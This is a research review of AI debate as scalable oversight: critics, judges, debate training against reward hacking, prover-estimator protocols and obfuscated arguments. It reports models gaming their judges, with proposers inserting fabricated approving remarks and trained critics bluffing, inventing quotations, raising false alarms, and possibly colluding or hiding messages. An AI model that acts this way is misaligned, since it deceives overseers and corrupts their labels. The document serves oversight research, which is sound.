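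### When the judge benefits from a critic

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings.

The successful judges also checked the critic's objection instead of repeating it. On one programming task, the critic objected that the program accepted impossible requests for small trees. The judge worked out the smallest possible value itself, made up a test that neither debater had mentioned, and found that the program failed it. On another task, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed for the input 0. The gpt-oss-20B judge drew up a table that included a special case for 0, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with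 99% confidence.

According to a model's ratings of the transcripts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, 31% after debate and 16% after a single critique. For the three successful judges, the figure was at least 91% whenever a critic was present. No human checked these ratings. The experiment also cannot show which of the two conditions matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions held or failed together in each.

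The successful judges' macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, so an overseer could have used the critic's verdict as the label, without any judge, and done about as well. The judge is meant to guard against misleading critics, but nobody had trained these critics to win, so the experiment barely tested that safeguard.

A critic helps a better judge less. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model already acting as critic, the judge's unaided macro-F1 rose from 66 to 80. Debate stayed at about 84, and its lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

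The results also depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own counterexample, and the smaller Qwen judge sometimes responded by reporting bugs that didn't exist. A simpler prompt improved the verdicts it gave without a critic and cut debate's lead to 7.3 points. The same change made gpt-oss-20B perform worse, partly because it began to produce malformed verdicts.

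### One critique is usually enough

In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate on 94–99% of problems. Rebuttals made no measurable difference but were expensive. Excluding the cost of the proposed answer, a label for a programming task in the larger Qwen pairing cost about $0.016 from the judge alone, $0.021 with a single critique and $0.059 with a debate. For the Gemini pairing on logic puzzles, the costs were $0.06, $0.13 and $0.49.

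This holds for labelling finished answers with models not trained to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning on debates, an extra rebuttal did help when the judge was weak.

### What human judges gain from a debate

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

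Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help: accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is within chance.

The judges started below 50% partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers balanced each group so that about half the people held a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, and wrote the false statements to fit that belief. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether debate can correct mistaken judges, and debate did correct some of them.

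Judges who are right 57.6% of the time are a poor source of labels. If the overseer flags whichever statement the judge rejects, 42.4% of the flags mark a true statement. J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.15, compared with 0.7 for the labeller in the earlier batch of 1,000. With the same error rates on that batch, these judges would catch 173 of the 300 wrong answers and flag 297 of the 700 right ones. About 37% of their flags would be correct, compared with 30% for flagging at random.

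Even the 57.6% is uncertain. It means 53 of 92 judges were right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. The improvement over the judges' own first answers is statistically significant, but their final accuracy could still be no better than a coin toss.

An overseer can get better labels from the same judges by using their reported confidence. Before any group discussion, 61.3% of all judges who read a debate chose correctly. Among those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% did. An overseer could keep only these confident verdicts and leave the other statements unlabelled. Small groups that voted, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, reached 65.3%. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy.

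Confidence is a less reliable guide when the judge has heard only one side. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people check a model's answers to questions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban by searching online. The participants became more confident even in wrong answers. In the team's earlier experiment, people who could question GPT-3.5 and read one argument for each side got 73% of questions right, while GPT-3.5 alone got 75%. A person who relies on their own knowledge when they have it and otherwise trusts the model can score well without catching any of the errors that matter.

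Carro and colleagues found mixed results for model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than panels of three, as one would expect if the copies make correlated errors.

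Claude Sonnet 4 was still far more accurate than the people after the debate, probably because it had learned the relevant facts in training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would also explain the strong results when the story was hidden from the judge.

### Critics that invent flaws

A critic can also make labels worse by objecting to right answers. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics wrongly objected to 0.8–1.7% of all answers on logic puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on code. About a third of all objections from the weakest critic, Qwen3.5-35B, were to correct programs. The stronger Qwen critic once traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that lowered a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its trace. A judge that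 could run the program would have been able to resolve the dispute.

In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. On naturally occurring bugs, human trainers preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because it invented fewer problems. A search procedure let the developers adjust how aggressively CriticGPT looked for bugs, but a more aggressive search also produced more invented ones.

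OpenAI's later code reviewer is deliberately cautious. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reviewer should comment only when the expected benefit of a correct comment exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code improved its catch rate and precision. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, though a change does not prove that the comment was right.

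They recommend the opposite balance for training, where catching mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms. This is reasonable up to a point, since no human has to read the false alarms, but those alarms still do harm under GRPO.

Recent critics still miss many errors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had gpt-5.6-terra review short Python programs written by another company's model. The faulty programs had passed the tests that the reviewer could see and failed hidden ones, so the easy bugs were already gone. A single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. When a program counted as flagged if the reviewer objected in any of eight readings, the catch rate rose to 30.0%, with false alarms on 16.0% of correct programs. In a batch with 300 wrong and 700 right answers, those rates would give 90 correct flags and 112 false alarms.

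Pooling 20 readings from three kinds of reviewer raised both the share of faulty programs caught, to 48.2%, and the share of correct programs flagged, to 36.0%. The difference between the two rates fell slightly, from 14.0 points to 12.2.

Clearer instructions helped more. On scientific code, the reviewer had been objecting that single steps did not solve the whole problem. When Dong told it which step to review, false alarms fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, though the catch rate also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. The difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate nearly doubled, from 19.0 to 36.8 percentage points.

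Flaws in the answer key cause some misses and false alarms. Of 57 faulty programs that the reviewers had never flagged, two model raters judged that 44 failed on behaviour that the task description left open. Elasky and colleagues reviewed another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, and found at least one defect in the description or tests of 57% of tasks. A critic can correctly predict that a program will fail a flawed test even though the program does what the description asks.

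An unreliable critic may be more useful as an adviser than as a labeller. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the small model Phi-4-mini criticized answers by the larger Phi-4, which then revised them. Phi-4's first-try score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. With misleading critiques, it could do slightly worse than with none. To train on the critiques, Jin and colleagues kept only those that led to a correct revised answer, so the training method still needs a way to check answers.

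### Letting the models settle their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing debate with cooperation. Two models answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, identifies the premise or step that causes the disagreement, and keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. They repeat this until they agree or have used five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and decides.

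The test used 620 cases from hard multiple-choice exams in which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. Weak judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with cooperation, compared with 49.2% after debate and 57.0% after reading two separate consultants. Choosing between the two models' answers at random would give 50%, so the debates did not help these judges choose. A stronger judge did slightly better with debate than with cooperation.

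The judge has almost no role in the cooperative version. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every exam, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy therefore comes from the models, and it is not especially high. The better model in each pair started with the right answer in 64.6% of cases on average, so an overseer who knew which model was better could have used its first answer without the discussion.

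When the two models agree on a wrong answer, it gets a false pass with no recorded objection. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They assume that both models are honestly looking for the truth. Training could undermine that assumption if it rewarded the models whenever the judge accepted their answer, because they could then earn the reward just by agreeing.

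## Training a model against a debate opponent

The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested had not been trained to win debates. In debate training, the developer rewards the proposer when the judge passes an answer and rewards the critic when the judge flags it, so both learn together. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate with this kind of training in mind. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first turn, so users never see a critique or rebuttal.

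### How both sides learn

The main test of the idea is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The proposer solves a problem, the critic comments on the solution, and a judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward is the share of votes that say the answer is right, and the critic's reward is the remaining share, so six such votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

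One model plays both roles, with different prompts. For each question, the training procedure picks one turn at random and has the model write several versions of it. If that turn is the critique, every version responds to the same solution, so a critique can score better than the others only by changing more votes, not by responding to an easier solution.

The critic gets the same reward for a correct flag as for a false alarm. In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, the judge flags 310, so a critic's average reward would be 0.31. The critic could raise that average by at most 0.06 by exposing the 60 wrong answers that pass, but by up to 0.63 by persuading the judge to flag the 630 right answers that pass. As the proposer improves, false alarms account for a larger share of the reward the critic can still gain.

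The team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible regardless of the facts. The team accepts that the critic may lie, because only the proposer's first turn has to be correct, but lies still matter if they distort the proposer's reward.

### What debate changed

The model being trained was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers had the answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded right answers directly. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded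 it.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using true answers. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the judge-alone peak, but acknowledges that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

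With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. This difference matters more than the two points, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training then.

Slower training may explain part of this stability. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so exploits had less opportunity to develop. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because when the team matched proposers against critics from slightly different points in one run, neither side was consistently improving after the 40% mark, which suggests that learning had settled.

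When trained against the judge alone, the proposer learned to add made-up remarks from the judge or a critic to its solutions. About 90% of its outputs did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and a colleague learns at lunchtime only that the eighth of nine letters is finished. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128 and added made-up approving remarks from the judge and a critic, and the real judge accepted the answer. The correct answer is 704. The proposer's solution wrongly treated the ninth letter as always typed first after lunch, when it could be typed at any point in the afternoon or already be finished.

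The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, the proposer did not develop the impersonation behavior, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally said a problem was flawed.

Two changes to the judge-only method did not help. When the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, reward hacking came sooner. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

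The judge's reward can rise on new questions even as the policy gets worse at them, so testing on new questions does not reveal the problem if the developer looks only at that reward. Training on true answers produced a large gap between reward on training problems and on held-out ones, and the gap was much smaller with training on the judge's verdicts. The team suggests that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

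### How a trained critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long critiques. The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to prepare for any objection. The team thinks current models will learn to exploit the judge in debate training unless developers restrain the players.

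To remedy this, the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic in proportion to any excess, but let it reason privately at any length. Peak accuracy was similar with all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, though accuracy held. It is unknown how much longer critiques could get before accuracy collapses.

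The hundred-word limit also restricts honest criticism. In one case, the proposer minimized an expression by using a value that no positive numbers could produce. The critic explained this within the limit, and the judge confirmed it with its own calculation. But an error that takes a page to explain would not fit, and the judge might then accept the answer.

The critic's tricks cause false alarms, while the proposer's tricks cause false passes. To track both, the researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

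MCC = (correct passes × correct flags − false passes × false alarms) / √(passed × flagged × right × wrong)

Here is how each kind of exploitation would look in the batch of 1,000 answers, 700 of them right.

| Change in the judge's verdicts | Proposer's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Proposer misleads the judge: catch rate falls from 80% to 20% | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Critic misleads the judge: share of right answers flagged rises from 10% to 50% | 0.41 | 0.28 |

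MCC falls in both cases, but comparing the proposer's reward with the share of right answers shows which side is responsible. A falling reward alone is ambiguous, because the critic may be exposing more real errors. But if 70% of the answers are right and the judge passes only 41%, at least 29% of all answers must be right answers that the judge rejected.

Telling the critic to be honest did not prevent the problem. The default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By late training it rarely conceded, and it behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles won a few votes but seldom a majority.

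A proposer whose prompt told it to give wrong answers also learned during training to ignore that instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The team calls this a relatively mild test and did not try models that had learned to mislead through training.

*RLAC* (2025) instead restrains the critic by making it name a specific requirement that the answer probably violates. An external validator then checks whether the answer violates it, so the critic earns nothing for length or emphasis. The method needs a validator that can check the requirement. Checking is easy if the critic says that a program fails on an empty list, but much harder if it says that a safety argument rests on a doubtful assumption.

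### Weaker judges and rebuttals

The DeepMind team also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. When this judge worked alone, reward hacking happened faster. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With both the critique and the rebuttal, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it reached with the standard judge and one critique. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge.

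The weakened judge's MCC started lower, but with a rebuttal it declined at about the same rate as the standard judge's with one critique. The team concludes that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at first, which is another reason not to choose a judge by its score on a fixed set of answers.

The debates were poor. The critic mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals. Almost all of its valid objections were to copying mistakes. When the proposer could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal.

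### Rewarding the critic for the truth

A developer who has some true answers could reward the critic for accuracy instead of for winning. The team tried two versions of this, training only the critic and keeping the proposer fixed. In the first, the critic gave its own verdict and earned reward if that verdict was right. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. In the second, the critic earned reward only if the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved slowly.

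The model could evidently learn to recognize errors, so the difficulty was getting the judge to accept its criticisms. The team suggests that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict. The first version looks more useful for producing labels, since its critic is really a trained judge. But that critic learned from true answers, and the experiment does not show how well it would do on a kind of question for which none are available.

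### Does the critic need training?

In an early experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained Llama3-8B to defend assigned answers in debates about stories that the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and a version of direct preference optimization trained it to favor the one that left the judge more confident in its assigned answer.

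The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over this training. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such trend. After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words, which probably helped the judge because it could see only the quoted parts of the story.

Refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. One-turn debates, which left no room for refutation, worked as well as two-turn debates. The experiment shows that training can make arguments more informative, but it does not show that training makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the researchers assigned the answers.

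*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its work with that of Wells and colleagues (2026), who did train the model that writes the answers, the proposer. The proposer's accuracy on mathematics problems rose during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge marked more and more correct solutions as wrong. In a version with more turns, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

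A policy's accuracy can rise while the labels get worse, because the policy can improve as long as J stays above zero. A judge that catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 50% of right ones still has a J of 0.3, but in the batch of 1,000, only 41% of the answers it flags would be wrong. Anyone reusing the flags, for example to filter data or warn users, should measure their precision separately.

The DeepMind team attributes some of the difference between the two experiments to the problems used in each. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems in their experiment, and they had limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

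Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question without training anything, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker judge gave every pair a score J(a, c), its probability that solution a is correct after reading critique c. In the idealized version, the method selects the solution that does best against its most damaging critique:

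selected solution = the a with the highest value of min over c of J(a, c)

The researchers can simulate more training of the proposer by drawing more solutions to choose from, and more training of the critic by drawing more critiques. They can vary the two separately. When they also drew 20 rebuttals for each critique, one problem cost about $500.

On programming problems, choosing from more solutions by the judge's score alone raised the pass rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the fall in accuracy. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or Lean proofs. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. In a follow-up posted with the results, extra critiques helped much more when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over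 them.

In one of Arcadia Alignment's examples of a successful critique, the judge correctly flagged a faulty program but accepted false arithmetic as the reason. The program had to calculate how many random steps, on average, it takes to visit every point of a small network. For a centre joined to two other points, the program's formula gives 6. The critic objected that the correct number was 4, but it is 5. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a weaker critique and no chance after this one. The same kind of mistake about a correct program could have produced a false alarm.

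The two groups disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary DeepMind experiments, debate against fixed critics did no better than the judge alone, and the team concluded that training both sides is essential. A likely explanation for the disagreement is that selection among 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run. Training can teach the proposer new tricks against a particular critic, whereas selection can only choose from what the proposer already writes. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that stronger pressure might reveal a benefit from training the critic. Its main experiments covered 28 problems, so they could easily have missed a small benefit.

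### From mathematics to questions without answers

Mathematics is a useful test because researchers can withhold the answers from training and still use them to measure accuracy. The DeepMind experiment shows that a weaker judge and a trained critic can keep accuracy from falling without any true answers in the reward. This result may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows, where there are reasons to expect more trouble.

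The standard judge could solve two-thirds of the problems itself, so it could often check a critic's claim by calculating. A judge of a research plan or a policy proposal has less to calculate, and may find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that is only stated confidently. The weakened judge was closer to that position, and the critic swayed it easily. The judge and the policy were also similar kinds of model, unlike a human and the much more capable system they oversee.

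Mathematics may have made debate harder in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of whether the reasoning was sound. A critic could expose a bad step without showing that the answer was wrong, so the judge might still have to solve the problem. Exposing the bad step would be enough if the overseer cared about the reasoning itself.

Choosing the settings is also difficult. A developer could notice that the critic was winning almost every debate without having any correct answers, but would need some correct answers to know whether a 150-word limit had kept accuracy stable. The team proposes using a stronger model's verdicts in place of correct answers when it tests debate on tasks without clear answers. Those verdicts may be unreliable, since the policy in the reasoning-judge experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues fooled the stronger model too.

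Debate training also assumes that the two models compete. Models already disposed to mislead the overseer could instead collude, with the critic not pointing out the proposer's errors. The DeepMind team starts from models that it expects not to collude and relies on the opposing rewards to keep them from learning to collude.

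## Wrong arguments that nobody can refute in time

Debate can fail even if the models do not collude, because a critic may detect that an answer is wrong but be unable to show where the argument for it goes wrong.

### How a short debate could settle a long argument

The 2018 debate proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei rests on a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Suppose an answer depends on 1,000 steps of reasoning, and the judge has time to check only one. The opponent says which half of the argument contains an error, then which half of that half, and so on until one step remains, which the judge checks. This takes ten choices for 1,000 steps and twenty for a million.

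*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large change to software, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function through that input, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the live system uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

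In the formal version, the judge has only polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With ideal debaters, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent can always tell which half contains the error, but real models cannot always do this.

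### Errors that neither side can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions, with human judges. Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules several times to stop debaters from evading questions or exploiting ambiguous wording. They still faced the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument that contained a fatal error, but neither side knew where the error was.

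The product of two very large prime numbers gives a simple example. A standard test quickly shows that the product is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The opponent knows this from the test but would have to factor the number to say which one.

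Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain why the test is much easier to verify than the 1,000 statements. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains false claims, but the debater does not need to know which ones are false.

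Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. In two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. The steps a judge checks are always correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in an obfuscated one.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 500 for a 50% chance. An opponent who could locate the error would lead the judge to it in ten choices.

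One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras required in a 2024 protocol. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the opponent express doubt without locating the error. A prover answers the question and defends the answer, and the opponent, called an estimator, assigns probabilities to the prover's claims.

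1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover gets a small starting reward, which is higher on average if the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims and their combinations. Together, these imply a new probability for the original claim.
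4. If the prover said "too low" and the new probability is higher, the prover earns a reward proportional to the difference. If the new probability is lower, the prover loses in the same proportion. The rule is reversed for "too high". The estimator's gains are the prover's losses.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. Once a claim is simple enough, a human judges it, and the verdict takes the place of the new probability.

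Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and the claim holds only if all ten are true. Exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim 90%. These figures are consistent because one of the ten is certainly false. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says 90% is too low, the prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The subclaim is true nine times in ten, so the prover's average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The estimator therefore loses nothing on average, even though it never finds the false subclaim.

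But the estimator could report the same figures when all ten subclaims are true. An honest prover would then gain only 0.1 from the human's verdict, or 0.001 with 1,000 subclaims. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion depends on all 1,000 subclaims being true, ρ is 1,000. If the conclusion is that most published studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

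The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the human must judge the final claims correctly. Under these assumptions, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average whatever the estimator does, where d is the number of times the players split a claim. For any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly.

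The theorem's conditions are strict. It guarantees accuracy above 1 − 5ε if stability and the prover's ability to answer each fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three splits (d = 3), each may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because the construction uses the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so it keeps up with the prover's tactics. The first preprint, from 2025, had an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects with a new definition of stability. The guarantee may not hold under looser rules.

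### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of question. One debater splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them, the same ρ as before. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the first debater loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge it.

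Suppose a model's answer is that two-thirds of the papers in a field support its claim, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must then be miscounted, so checking ten of those at random finds an error about 94% of the time. If the answer were instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper could change the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The limit on ρ excludes arguments like the second one.

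This protocol gives a guarantee for each question, while prover-estimator debate gives one only on average. Each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does. The opponent needs to know only how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false.

A single debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels of subclaims, that bound is 1/64, so a 95% chance of catching the answer could take 191 debates, most of them ending with a human judgement. That is a lot of work for one label, though checking every branch would take 970,299 judgements if each claim has 99 subclaims.

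Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol, whatever its debating rules, can do much better if the only way to learn what a human would judge is to ask. For the argument with 1,000 essential steps, any checker that gives the right verdict at least 90% of the time, whether the argument is sound or flawed, needs at least 800 human judgements. An opponent that can recognize the false step without asking could avoid this limit, but no opponent can recognize it that way in an obfuscated argument.

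The limit on ρ also excludes many correct arguments. Every step of a mathematical proof usually matters, so an honest debater with a long, correct proof would lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the less exact ones.

The theory of debate also assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by repeatedly restoring a single model to a saved state, so that its answer to one question cannot depend on the others. In the paper's experiment, an image classifier replaced the human judge. The checker consulted the classifier about 76 times, even for a computation that would otherwise have needed 67 million calls to it. This method, too, works only if the result would stay the same when a small share of the judgements changed.

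### True evidence can still mislead

A debater can also make an argument whose claims are all correct but whose overall implication misleads the judge. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem and changed the rules so that the opponent could dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a case where the verdict is right but the debater slants what else the judge learns. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The debater can prove this with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, and leave out equally good evidence that suggests another cause. The label "unsafe" is correct, but if the overseer later uses the same transcript to decide who was responsible, the decision may be wrong even though every statement in the debate was true.

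Their proof is about a formal debate where one side reports a long series of probabilities. The debater can shift each report slightly in a chosen direction with almost no effect on its chance of winning, and together the shifts encode a hidden message. The proof covers only shifts smaller than 1/2,400, so the message is guaranteed to carry substantial information only after millions of reports. It also covers only what an observer could infer from the transcript, not what people would come to believe. The proof is therefore weak evidence about ordinary debates in words, though a debater who chooses among true facts has much more freedom than one who adjusts probabilities.

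As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge either an error in one report or a persistent slant across many. Checking 100 reports together can reveal a slant about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single report, but it takes the judge more work.

### When judges share a blind spot

These protocols eventually reach a claim that a person has to judge, and most of the theory assumes that the person gets it right. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this for AI safety research, where the person might have to judge how relevant an experiment is to whether a model is scheming. Experts may disagree about that no matter how finely the argument is broken down.

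When false steps are rare, even occasional mistakes in checking matter. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore accounts in its guarantees for how often people carry out a check incorrectly. Suppose that each of the 300 wrong answers in the earlier batch of 1,000 rests on a 1,000-step argument with one false step, and that the other 700 arguments are sound. A person checks ten steps of each argument, misses 20% of the false steps they see and wrongly rejects 1% of the true ones. They would reject about 31 of the wrong answers and 67 of the right ones. About 32% of the rejected answers would be wrong, compared with 30% if answers were rejected at random.

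In debates too, systematic errors do more damage than random slips. In the February 2026 talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots, and proposed juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can make matters worse when the jurors share a bias.

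For example, if each of eleven jurors independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If a persuasive but misleading argument lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the majority's chance falls to about 25%. A debater trained to win would look for such arguments.

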